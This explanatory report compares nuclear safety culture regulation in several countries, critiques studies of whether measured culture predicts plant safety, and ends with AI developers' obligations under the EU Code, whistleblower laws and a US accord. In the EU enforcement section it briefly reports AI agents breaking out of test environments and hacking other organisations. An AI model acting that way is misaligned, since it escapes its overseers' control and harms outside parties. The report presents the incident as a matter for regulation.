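Canadian regulations require anyone applying for a reactor licence to describe how they will promote and support safety culture. *REGDOC-2.1.2, Safety Culture*, from the national regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), requires power plants to assess their safety culture at least every five years. The assessment must cover a range of jobs and departments, combine figures with interviews or similar evidence, and use methods that another team could repeat. Uranium mines and other large nuclear facilities only have to document their commitment to safety culture.

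These requirements bind an existing plant only once they are part of its licence. Most plants use a team of employees and outsiders for the assessment. The CNSC considers it best practice to include someone from another licensee or industry.

The CNSC defines safety culture neutrally, as the features of a workplace that influence workers' views of how important safety is to the organisation. Its first principle is that every organisation has a safety culture, so a Canadian inspector can call one weak without contradiction. The definition also suits the binding duty, which is to find out what the culture is like.

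After a bad result, a licensee "should" draw up an improvement plan with goals and deadlines. This is guidance, but a licensee that doesn't follow it should explain how else it will meet the requirements. A licensee would breach its licence by skipping the assessment, but not just for getting a very poor result.

This arrangement avoids much of the difficulty the NRC saw in a rule, because nobody has to decide how much of a questioning attitude the law requires. Managers also have less reason to hide bad results. But a company could assess its culture every five years and change little in between.

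An earlier Canadian draft would have required licensees to send the regulator a summary of each assessment, according to comments on it that the CNSC published. The final document's section on assessment reports is only guidance. When the CNSC first consulted on the subject, it found general support but some concern about whether licensees would have enough flexibility.

Finland's duty is broader. Its regulations require organisations to maintain a good safety culture when they design, build, run or dismantle a nuclear plant. Managers must show their commitment to safety and encourage staff to report anything that endangers it. The regulator, STUK, employs specialists in how organisations work, who inspect alongside its engineers. They must judge what counts as "good", the kind of subjective decision the NRC has tried to avoid, but they can ask a company to improve without waiting for it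 to break another rule.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) thought existing ways of measuring safety culture were not good enough, so in 2022 it commissioned a new questionnaire from a team at Alliance Manchester Business School. *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023) describes how the researchers reviewed earlier models, interviewed experts and workers, and asked people to think aloud as they read draft questions. The full version has 60 questions in six areas: senior leadership, line management, accountability, reporting, willingness to challenge, and how involved and valued workers feel.

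The team tested a revised version on 3,480 people at 15 of the 17 organisations that run Britain's nuclear sites. Workers at organisations with higher scores also rated their organisation's safety performance more highly. That is weak evidence, since a contented worker may give high marks to everything, so the researchers also asked ONR inspectors to rate the organisations. Those the inspectors rated highly scored significantly better in all six areas than those they rated poorly. The best organisations outscored the middling ones only in senior leadership, accountability and reporting.

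The inspectors' ratings are a better test because they don't come from the workers who answered the questionnaire. But inspectors form opinions partly from how open and well led a company seems, which the questionnaire also covers. The two measures may therefore agree only because workers and inspectors get similar impressions. Fifteen organisations is also a very small sample to divide into three groups.

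The detailed scores are probably more useful than the totals. On a scale of 1 to 5, workers gave their line managers 4.28 for acting consistently with what they said about safety, but senior leaders only 3.40. Each organisation received a report comparing it with the rest of the industry. The ONR encourages companies to use the questionnaire but does not require it, and recommends combining it with interviews and other evidence. Companies can therefore use low scores to decide where to look for problems, and are not penalised for them.

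### Fukushima and Japan's old regulator

Unlike these regulators, Japan's has had to decide, after a catastrophe, whether a company should be allowed to run a nuclear plant at all.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Three reactors melted down and about 160,000 people fled (Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*). Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 that the disaster was "profoundly manmade".

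The commission found that TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami as high as the site could cut off all electricity. TEPCO did not prepare for this, and the regulator did not require it to. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the commission concluded that the companies had captured it. One official safety body had asked the companies to write the explanation of why they did not need to plan for a long loss of power.

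In its 2015 report on the Fukushima accident, the IAEA blamed a widespread assumption in Japan that such an accident was unthinkable. This was a basic assumption in Schein's sense, and the regulator shared it with the companies it regulated. A Japanese inspector working from a list of safety culture traits would probably not have thought to question it. The IAEA has since written about the need to assess the "prevailing assumptions regarding safety" in nuclear organisations.

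### Judging whether TEPCO was fit to operate

In 2012 Japan created an independent regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA). In 2013 TEPCO asked the NRA to approve safety upgrades at two reactors, Units 6 and 7 of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. The plant is on Japan's northern coast and has seven reactors, making it the largest nuclear plant in the world.

The NRA could check the new sea defences and pumps as it would at any other plant, but it also considered whether TEPCO, the company responsible for Fukushima, was fit to run reactors. In December 2017 it approved the design changes and concluded that TEPCO was eligible as an operator, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF), an industry body. TEPCO wrote seven basic principles into the plant's operational safety programme, which the NRA has to approve. One was a promise not to put economics ahead of safety, so something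 close to a definition of safety culture became a formal commitment by one company.

Within three years, TEPCO gave the NRA reason to doubt its decision. In 2020 an employee entered the central control room with someone else's identity card. The NRA then learned that security equipment in several places had been out of order for long periods. TEPCO was making final preparations to restart the two reactors when the NRA gave the equipment failures a red rating, the worst of four colours and the lowest it had given any operator (Newsday).

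In April 2021, the NRA prohibited TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant or loading it into the reactors (World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities*). A reactor cannot run without fuel, so this in effect banned the plant from operating. The NRA also placed the plant in the second-worst of its five categories, which resemble the columns of the NRC's Action Matrix. In May 2022, the NRA judged that the plant's safety activities had shown prolonged or significant deterioration.

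The ban lasted two years and eight months. NRA inspectors spent 4,268 hours on additional inspections, more than three times the hours the NRC now plans for a year of routine inspections at a typical two-reactor site. In December 2023, the NRA's chairman, Shinsuke Yamanaka, visited the plant with another commissioner. They later met TEPCO's president, who described an office under his direct supervision that observed how staff behaved on security matters.

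On 27 December, the NRA lifted the ban and decided it had no reason to change its 2017 conclusion about TEPCO's fitness. "We are only at the starting line," Yamanaka said, adding that the company still had to improve its culture and internal communication.

This was the clearest case of a regulator judging an operator's character, and it shows how hard it is for a regulator to declare an operator unfit. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa was TEPCO's only workable nuclear plant. The company needed the income to pay for dismantling Fukushima Daiichi and compensating the people affected (KION). Declaring TEPCO unfit would have threatened both.

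Regulators also have no obvious test for deciding, yes or no, whether a company is fit. The ban was easier to justify because the NRA could point to broken equipment and the misuse of a card. TEPCO also knew roughly what it had to fix to get the ban lifted. The case therefore supports the IAEA's advice to avoid verdicts on a whole culture. The seven principles may have been the most useful part of the 2017 decision, since the NRA can keep holding TEPCO to them.

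### Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2026

TEPCO restarted Unit 6 in January 2026, after nearly 14 years offline and a short delay over a faulty safety alarm (World Nuclear News' *Tepco restarts Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactor*). The reactor passed its final inspection before commercial operation in April and was running in November. Unit 7 will start more than a year late because TEPCO is behind schedule on a facility to protect against terrorist attacks (Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026)).

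Meanwhile, TEPCO has had more security failures. The account in 日本時事新聞's *柏崎刈羽原発で同僚のIDカード使い退域、新潟県が東電に要請 ゲート不具合は2016年頃から* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on official documents, describes four that came to light between November 2025 and October 2026:

- An employee with responsibility for protecting secret information copied secret security documents and took them home. The NRA rated this white, moved the plant from the first category to the second, and began an additional inspection.
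- TEPCO then looked for similar cases and found secret files in shared folders at its headquarters, at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and at both of its Fukushima plants. The NRA extended its inspection.
- A control room operator took off his jacket, and his identity card with it, and got stuck at an exit gate. A colleague used his own card to let him out. The gate should have refused the card. The NRA rated this green, the mildest colour.
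- Another employee entered protected areas 15 times after his security clearance had expired, because somebody had entered the wrong date in a computer. The NRA also rated this green.

On 19 November 2026, the government of Niigata Prefecture, where the plant is located, asked TEPCO to identify the organisational causes of these repeated failures. The day before, Yamanaka had said that the number of green cases concerned him a little, but that he saw no common cause behind them and no connection to the red rating of 2021. He had earlier pointed out that the employee in 2020 used another person's card to enter and start work, whereas the two operators in 2026 immediately realised their mistake and reported it.

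Yamanaka has a point about the operators. Reporting your own mistake to a supervisor and a guard is what a good safety culture should produce, and the employee in 2020 probably wouldn't have done it.

But the gate is more worrying. Gates at the plant had often failed this way since about 2016. TEPCO's maintenance contract ended in 2018, and the manufacturer stopped repairing and replacing parts in 2020. TEPCO made no definite plan to replace the system and kept it running with spares and parts taken from other equipment. Staff could see the faults on the security monitors and had a procedure for closing a faulty gate, but they often left it open because most faults cleared on their own within minutes. At Davis-Besse, too, staff kept dealing with a recurring symptom without asking what it meant.

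The gates were therefore already failing in 2017, when the NRA found TEPCO fit to operate, and were still failing in 2023, when the NRA lifted a ban it had imposed over security. The employee who copied secret documents had been doing so since 2020 and had sent photographs of documents to 16 colleagues (张's *日本福岛核电站反恐机密信息管理有漏洞* (2026)).

These facts support Niigata's view that TEPCO should look for a shared cause, but they do not prove that one exists. Scrutiny this close would uncover more small failures at any plant, and the wrong date may have been only a typing error. The NRA plans to discuss whether the cases are connected when its additional inspection ends, which had not happened by mid-November.

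### Who watches the regulator's culture

Before Fukushima, nuclear authorities mostly treated safety culture as a matter for operators. Afterwards, the regulator's part was harder to ignore. In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a body of mostly wealthy countries with nuclear programmes, published *The Safety Culture of an Effective Nuclear Regulatory Body*. Senior officials from national regulators drew up its five principles. Under these principles, regulators should show leadership for safety at every level, hold all their staff responsible for setting an example, encourage cooperation and open communication, take a systematic view of safety as a whole, and keep learning and assessing themselves.

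These five closely resemble the traits that regulators look for in operators, and they have the same weakness. Japan's old regulator could have sincerely agreed with all of them. The commission mainly criticized that regulator's dependence on the ministry and the industry, which better staff attitudes would not have fixed. A regulator's culture probably matters most once the regulator has the legal independence to act on what its staff find.

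Good attitudes are still necessary, because a regulator's employees must be able to tell their managers that a decision is wrong. The NRC has two formal procedures for this. Staff can refuse to concur with a document before the agency adopts it, as the Midwest office did over the 2026 inspection changes, or file a "differing professional opinion".

*Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports on a private workshop and interviews with people who had worked at the NRC, including five former commissioners. They thought the agency's procedures for dissent were essential to its safety culture but took too long. Lutz and Cole recommend matching the effort spent on each objection to its importance for safety, and finding ways to settle some disputes without sending them up the hierarchy.

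That is reasonable if managers can tell early which objections matter. But the NRC did not see the boric acid at Davis-Besse as a serious danger, and a procedure for quickly dismissing minor concerns would not have helped there.

Lutz and Cole also note that the NRC ranked first among federal agencies of its size as a place to work between 2007 and 2010, but 23rd out of 26 in 2023. The drop is a bad sign for keeping experienced inspectors, though the ranking measures job satisfaction, not how seriously employees take safety. Employees may be unhappy because managers ignore their concerns, or because of their pay.

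The report's sponsor, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, wants the United States to build new reactors quickly. Lutz and Cole argue that meeting deadlines and working efficiently make safety possible rather than compete with it. Like INPO's similar claim about production, this argument is little help in the short term, because an NRC reviewer who finds a possible flaw in a reactor design a week before the deadline has to choose between safety and the deadline.

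## Whether measured safety culture predicts safety

The NRC, INPO and the IAEA all assume that a plant with a weak safety culture is more likely to become unsafe. If they are wrong, inspectors would do better to spend the time they give to culture on equipment. Even if they are right, they may not be able to measure culture well enough to tell weak plants from strong ones. The American nuclear industry is a good place to check, because the NRC and INPO collect comparable figures on every plant.

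### A survey of nearly every American plant

The most direct test used a survey that INPO sent in the summer of 2010 to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, including long-term contractors. Slightly under half replied. Morrow and colleagues, two of whom worked for the NRC and one for INPO, analysed 2,876 usable responses from 63 of the country's 65 sites.

Respondents rated 110 statements, such as "Training at this site provides me with the knowledge I need", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers used half of the responses to sort the statements into nine groups, or factors: management commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, decision-making, supervisors' responsibility for safety, questioning attitude, safety communication, personal responsibility, prioritizing safety, and training quality. They dropped 50 weak or repetitive statements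 and checked that the remaining 60 fell into the same groups in the other half of the responses.

A culture has to be shared, so the study also tested whether people at the same site gave similar answers. The overall score and four of the nine factors met the usual standard for a stable site average.

Finally, they compared each site's scores with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. The table gives the correlations for the overall score. A value of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship in which sites with higher scores had fewer problems. An asterisk marks a correlation large enough that chance would produce it less than one time in twenty.

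| Measure of performance | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations to the NRC from people at the site | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| All findings with a cross-cutting aspect | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Findings in human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Findings in problem identification and resolution | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Open cross-cutting issues | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Column of the Action Matrix | −0.23 | −0.30* |
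| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Output lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Injuries that kept people from normal work | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations are statistically significant, and chance alone would have produced about one. Some of the measures overlap, because the total includes both kinds of findings, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a pattern this consistent. The injury rate was the only measure with no significant result in either year, which is not very surprising, because a plant that prevents everyday workplace injuries can still be careless with its reactor.

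Morrow and colleagues found that open cross-cutting issues and Action Matrix columns were significantly related to culture only in 2011, and suggested that problems may build up before the NRC responds. But the correlations for the two years are too close to give this explanation much support. With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant, and the one for open issues was just below that in 2010 and just above it in 2011.

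The significant correlations are moderate. Squaring them shows that the culture score accounts for 7 to 20 per cent of the variation between sites. If you picked two sites at random, the one with the higher score would have the better record on one of these measures roughly 58 to 65 per cent of the time. This estimate assumes that scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true. The score therefore predicts better than chance, but not well enough to decide whether a particular plant is safe.

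Studies in other industries have found links of about the same size. Morrow and colleagues cite three reviews that pooled earlier research and found correlations of −0.22 to −0.39 between safety climate and accidents or injuries. They also describe a five-year study by Neal and Griffin in which a work group's safety climate predicted how safely its members behaved, but not the accident rate the following year.

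### How well the survey predicted the next year

Morrow and colleagues also tested how well the nine factors together could account for each outcome. For 2010, the factors accounted for 23 to 52 per cent of the variation in nine of the eleven measures. Chance could explain part of this, because with only 63 sites, nine columns of random numbers would account for about 15 per cent on average.

After the standard correction for this, the results for 2011 are mostly weak. The nine factors accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in allegations, 15 per cent in chemical impurities, 11 per cent in lost output, 10 per cent in injuries and 6 per cent in scrams. Only the results for allegations and chemical impurities were statistically significant. The corrected figure for a site's column in the Action Matrix was zero.

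Allegations are also the outcome most similar to what the survey measures, because workers who distrust their managers will tend both to give low scores and to call the NRC. The survey therefore partly predicted what the same workforce would tell the NRC. The 2010 result for allegations is less trustworthy than the 2011 one because a single site, which had 66 allegations when the average was six, accounts for about four-fifths of the variation. In 2011, no site had more than 16.

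Scrams and impurities are better tests because neither depends on anyone's opinion of the plant. Sites with higher culture scores did better on both measures in both years, which is probably the strongest evidence in the study.

The survey is much less useful for deciding which part of a culture to work on. A questioning attitude had the most consistent link with allegations, while personal responsibility predicted almost nothing because nearly everyone strongly agreed that they were responsible for safety. But most of the factors rise and fall together, and management commitment had a correlation of 0.98 with the overall score. When factors are this similar, estimates of their separate effects can be nonsensical. For example, among sites that were equal on the other eight factors, those where workers said safety came first had more allegations. Training quality had the strongest correlation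 of any factor with scrams in 2010, at −0.46, but almost none in 2011.

None of this shows that culture caused the results. The survey ran from June to August, so the 2010 figures include events from before anyone answered it. People who had just been through three scrams had good reason to give their plant a low score. Using the next year's results only partly solves this, because a plant that does badly one year often does badly the next, and the researchers did not adjust for each site's record in 2010. It is therefore unclear whether the NRC could have learned anything from the survey that it couldn't have learned from the plant's recent performance.

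Morrow and colleagues called their findings exploratory and said that a single survey could not establish a cause. They wanted repeated surveys over several years to find out whether culture consistently predicts performance. They also noted that no one has determined what score counts as healthy.

### Two NRC reviews that seem to disagree

The NRC has twice looked for a similar link in its own inspection records. In 2014, its staff's *Working Group Recommendations to Revise the Substantive Cross-Cutting Issue Process* concluded that open cross-cutting issues were "not a leading indicator" of decline. Licensees had moved to a worse column of the Action Matrix 86 times while they had no open issue. In ten of those cases, the NRC had identified a theme but not opened an issue.

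The review that McKenna sent to his director in 2023 seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It used data from 2007 to 2021 and sensibly excluded plants already in trouble by covering only those in Column 1. Among plants with 14 or more human performance findings in a year, 42.4 per cent moved to a worse column the next year, compared with 17.5 per cent of the rest. For problem identification and resolution, the reviewers set the threshold at six findings, and the figures were 43.2 and 17.0 per cent.

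Plants with many human performance findings were about 2.4 times as likely to decline (42.4 per cent against 17.5 per cent). For problem identification and resolution, the ratio is about 2.5. These differences are large for this field. Even so, about 58 per cent of the plants with many human performance findings stayed in Column 1.

The reviewers' cut-offs for human performance picked out roughly the worst tenth of plants, so they would give a warning flag to about ten of every 100 plants in Column 1. About four of those ten would decline the next year, as would about 16 of the 90 plants without a flag. About six of the ten flagged plants would therefore not decline, and the flag would miss about 16 of the 20 declines.

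This largely explains why the two reviews seem to disagree. In 2014 the staff counted the declines that came without a warning, and in 2023 they compared how often plants with and without a warning declined. A warning can more than double the odds that a plant will decline even if most declines come without one. The figure of 86 also means little by itself, because the working group did not report how often plants with an open issue went on to decline.

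The reviews also tested different things. Before 2015, the NRC opened an issue only if there were enough findings and it judged that the licensee was not dealing with them well enough. An open issue was also a formal warning, so some licensees may have improved because of it, which would make the warning look like a poor predictor even though it had worked. In 2014, NRC staff accepted that they could not prove whether this had happened, and said they could not call the process effective or ineffective.

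A flag this inaccurate might justify a closer look at a company, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty. McKenna's team estimated that a routine culture assessment would take 60 to 80 hours. Assessing the ten flagged plants would therefore take 600 to 800 hours, and about four of those plants were likely to decline.

Flagging plants is less worthwhile when few are declining, as in 2025, when only about one reactor in 20 was outside Column 1. If 5 per cent of unflagged plants declined each year and the risk ratio stayed at 2.4, 12 per cent of flagged plants would decline, so about seven flags in eight would be false alarms.

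### The NRC's thresholds and the evidence for them

The review's cut-offs of 14 and six are well below the 20 and 12 that the NRC requires for a theme. The NRC working group chose the higher numbers in 2014, using records from about 65 sites for 2009 to 2013. The median site had seven human performance findings a year and three in problem identification and resolution. The group set the thresholds at about the level that 3 per cent of sites reached in a year.

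The group reasoned that high thresholds would save work and still catch the sites with significant problems. It made two lists of sites that would have crossed the new thresholds in those five years, one for whole areas and one for single aspects. Palo Verde and Fort Calhoun are on both lists, and Browns Ferry is on one. Pilgrim and Arkansas Nuclear One are on neither, although by 2016 the NRC was inspecting both as Column 4 plants. They may have crossed a threshold in 2014, after the data ended, but that would not have been a very early warning.

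A plant with 15 findings in human performance, or seven in problem identification and resolution, therefore belongs to the group in which 42 per cent declined, but it has no theme under the NRC's rules. On this evidence, the NRC would catch more declines with lower thresholds, but it would also have more false alarms.

NRC staff gave the commissioners a different impression in June 2025, when they recommended keeping a simpler version of the programme. They wrote that plants which "reached cross-cutting theme thresholds" had been at least twice as likely to decline as plants without themes. But the review had tested plants with 14 and six findings, and most of those plants would have had no theme under the rules in force. The staff also dated the review to 2020, though their footnote cites the 2023 report.

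Felts had also overgeneralized the result earlier, describing a build-up of cross-cutting aspects as a meaningful sign of possible decline at plants in any column, although the comparison had covered only plants in Column 1.

The staff's conclusion may still be right, since it would be surprising if plants with 20 findings were safer than plants with 14. But few plants reach 20, and the risk does not always rise with the count. The 2023 review also looked at reactive inspections, which the NRC makes after a significant event. These were most strongly linked to a group of plants in the middle of the range, rather than to the plants with the most findings or allegations.

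### Do findings only predict more findings?

Every cross-cutting aspect belongs to a finding, so a plant with 14 human performance aspects has at least 14 findings. The 2023 result may therefore show only that plants with many small failures are more likely to have a bigger one, which is useful to know but isn't evidence about culture.

This appears to be a serious problem, because inspectors gave an aspect to about 80 per cent of Green findings every year from 2007 to 2021. McKenna's team thought this stability showed that inspectors understood the programme, and that it supported using aspects to look for cultural weaknesses. It could equally mean that the number of aspects adds little information to the number of findings. A better test would compare plants with the same number of findings but different causes. If plants whose findings came from carelessness declined more often than plants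 whose findings came from design flaws, the causes would give the NRC information that the number of findings doesn't.

Changes over time may also have inflated the risk ratio. McKenna reports that the number of Green findings fell by almost 75 per cent between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the NRC changed how it screened them. Most of the plants with 14 or more human performance findings must therefore come from the earlier years. Serious findings were also much more common in those years, so all plants were more likely to leave Column 1.

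Suppose that 30 per cent of plants left Column 1 each year before 2015 and 10 per cent afterwards, however many findings they had. If all the flagged plants came from the early period and the others were split evenly between the two, 30 per cent of flagged plants would leave Column 1, against 20 per cent of the rest. The risk ratio would be 1.5 even though the findings predicted nothing. The review used the same cut-off for all 15 years and describes no adjustment for differences between periods. Such differences probably do not explain the whole ratio of 2.4, but they could explain a good part of it.

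Inspectors' expectations are another possible source of error. An inspector who distrusts a plant may look harder, write up more small failures and be more willing to pursue a large one. When the risk from an event is borderline, NRC managers can choose whether to hold a reactive inspection, and McKenna's team thought that known worries about the plant's culture might influence the choice. White findings are less open to this bias because their colour depends largely on calculated risk.

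One check is to use outcomes that depend less on inspectors. The 2023 review included accident precursors, for which the threshold is a one-in-a-million chance of core damage. According to the NRC staff's summary, plants with many aspects were nearly twice as likely to have a precursor the next year, which suggests the count of aspects reflects more than inspectors' opinions. But McKenna's team found the strongest links with movement in the Action Matrix, and the NRC also counts any White finding on reactor safety as a precursor. The link therefore seems weaker for outcomes that depend less on inspectors' findings.

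The reviewers also compared several possible signs of weak culture with several outcomes, and divided the plants in more than one way. With that many comparisons, some apparent links will have come from chance, and the odd result for reactive inspections is a likely example. The results for human performance and for problem identification and resolution are harder to dismiss, because they are large and similar. But McKenna gives percentages without the number of plants, so readers can't work out how precise the results are.

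### Rare accidents and vague measurements

Severe accidents matter most, but they are too rare for any study of American plants to use as an outcome. If each of 95 reactors had a one in 10,000 chance of serious core damage in a year, the country would average about one such accident a century. Researchers have to use scrams, inspection findings and accident precursors instead, and assume that these smaller failures have the same causes as severe accidents.

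Davis-Besse shows why that assumption is risky. Its performance indicators were green, so a study that relied on them would have counted the plant as safe. If a survey had rated its culture as poor, the plant would then have counted as evidence that the survey did not predict safety. Errors like this make culture look less important than it is, so the weak correlations do not prove that the real effect is small.

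Measures of culture have similar faults. People can give flattering answers, as they did at the NIST reactor two years after its fuel melted. Scores may also reflect good general management more than attitudes to safety. Branch and Olson conclude from the research that safety culture cannot be separated from an organisation's wider culture. A plant with enough money, experienced staff and competent managers would probably have contented workers, clean pipes and few scrams even if it made no deliberate effort to build a safety culture.

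If money and experience explain both the scores and the scrams, a programme to improve attitudes could raise the scores without reducing scrams. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to make plants safer by changing their culture. It may not matter much to a regulator who only wants to know which plants to inspect more closely, since a low score would be useful whatever caused it.

The British questionnaire published in 2023 has not settled whether safety culture scores predict safety, because its designers compared workers' scores with inspectors' opinions rather than with later events. A more convincing study would survey the same plants every few years, compare plants with similar records but different scores, and count later scrams and equipment failures instead of inspectors' findings. INPO is best placed to run this study because it owns the 2010 survey data and already visits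 every site regularly.

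## What AI developers are already asked to do about internal safety culture

Several recent laws and promises address parts of safety culture, mainly at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of these, only the European Union's code of practice mentions culture by name. No regulator studies culture at AI companies the way the NRC does at a failing plant, and no industry body grades them the way INPO grades reactors.

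### The EU's risk culture measure

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk of a major accident. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published a Code of Practice that companies can sign to show that they comply. The experts who led the drafting assumed that its safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

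Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta declined to sign in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

Signatories promise to give someone at each level of the company responsibility for systemic risk. For example, they can put risk monitoring under an executive who does not also run research or product development. They also promise these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. They promise to "promote a healthy risk culture" too, so that the people responsible take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk".

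The Code gives seven examples of what a healthy risk culture looks like. The table pairs each with the nuclear trait it most resembles.

| Example in the Code | Closest nuclear trait |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff | Leadership safety values and actions |
| Staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk | Questioning attitude |
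| Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff who assess risk are independent enough to do so without bias | Leadership safety values and actions |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to | Environment for raising concerns |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports | Problem identification and resolution |
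| The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year | Environment for raising concerns |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | Environment for raising concerns |

The list covers speaking up well but covers little else well. It has no counterpart to the traits about work processes or personal accountability, which concern whether people work carefully when nobody has complained. "Balanced" is much weaker than INPO's "overriding priority", and weaker even than the NRC's "safety over competing goals". Because the seven items are only examples, joined by "and/or", a company could probably leave out several and still claim to have kept its promise.

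An official can easily check some of the examples, such as whether a company reminded its workers about the whistleblower policy this year. The survey is more useful but less reliable, as the flattering answers at the NIST reactor showed.

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The final report must include a root cause analysis, but the Code describes this as covering the model's outputs and what produced them, including any safeguards that failed. It does not require signatories to consider whether schedule pressure or a complacent team played a part, as an American reactor operator in Column 3 must.

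### How the EU enforces the Code

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, access models, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can also withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September. He said it was "high time" for developers "to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

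These powers enforce the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce risk but sets no duties about culture. The EU's position is therefore fairly close to that of American nuclear regulation. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to reduce a serious risk, but it seems unlikely to fine one merely because staff are reluctant to challenge a decision.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for the developers of the most advanced models. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the requests as less simple than their title suggested. In October the Office wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments that summer and hacked other organisations. It asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU, and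 how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The last of those questions is the most closely related to safety culture. The changes a company makes after an incident show whether it fixed the cause or only a symptom, the distinction that mattered most at Davis-Besse.

By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported that it was preparing separate investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, to begin in December or January, but a spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The case is legally uncertain because the Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. Signatories of the Code have also promised to manage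 risk during development, so they may have promised more than the Act can require.

The AI Office also has to trust much of what developers tell it. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers complained that the most demanding obligations rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. The Code's lead drafters had already called for the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A unit of that size could read many documents, but the Code does not provide for officials to sit in on a developer's meetings or interview a random sample of its staff.

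### Whistleblower laws

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did little to help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks they worried about were not illegal. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members.

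California responded with SB 53, a law in force since January 2026. It bans developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Protecting reports of danger addresses the letter's main complaint, since the danger need not involve anything illegal. But the law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

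Employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Developers with revenues above $500 million a year must also run an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they are doing about it, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, and a court can make the company pay their legal fees.

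The monthly update is a good idea that the nuclear rules lack. People stop reporting problems out of fear, but also because nothing seems to happen when they report them.

The law also protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, whereas the NRC's ban on retaliation covers any worker at a plant, including contractors' staff. Suppose an engineer who builds test environments at an AI company notices that one of them has an open route to the internet. Her job may not count as managing risk, and she may not think the gap could kill 50 people. She would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law.

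She might have a better case if her company's published safety framework promised to isolate its tests. SB 53 requires the largest developers to comply with their own frameworks, so breaking such a promise can bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million. As with TEPCO's seven principles, an outsider can then hold the company to its own promises, although this gives companies a reason to promise less.

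New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar disclosure duties on large developers but contains no whistleblower protection of its own. Senators from both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would let AI workers take retaliation complaints to the Department of Labor, as nuclear workers can.

In the EU, a 2019 directive protects whistleblowers in many fields, and the AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of the Act. The Code's drafters thought that existing protections had gaps and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office. Mätzler reports that the Office has since launched one. But the directive works through EU members' national laws, so it probably offers little protection to an engineer in San Francisco, where much of the relevant work is done.

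### The White House Accord

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's Code. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI in general). The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. They agreed to four layers of protection: technical controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026)).

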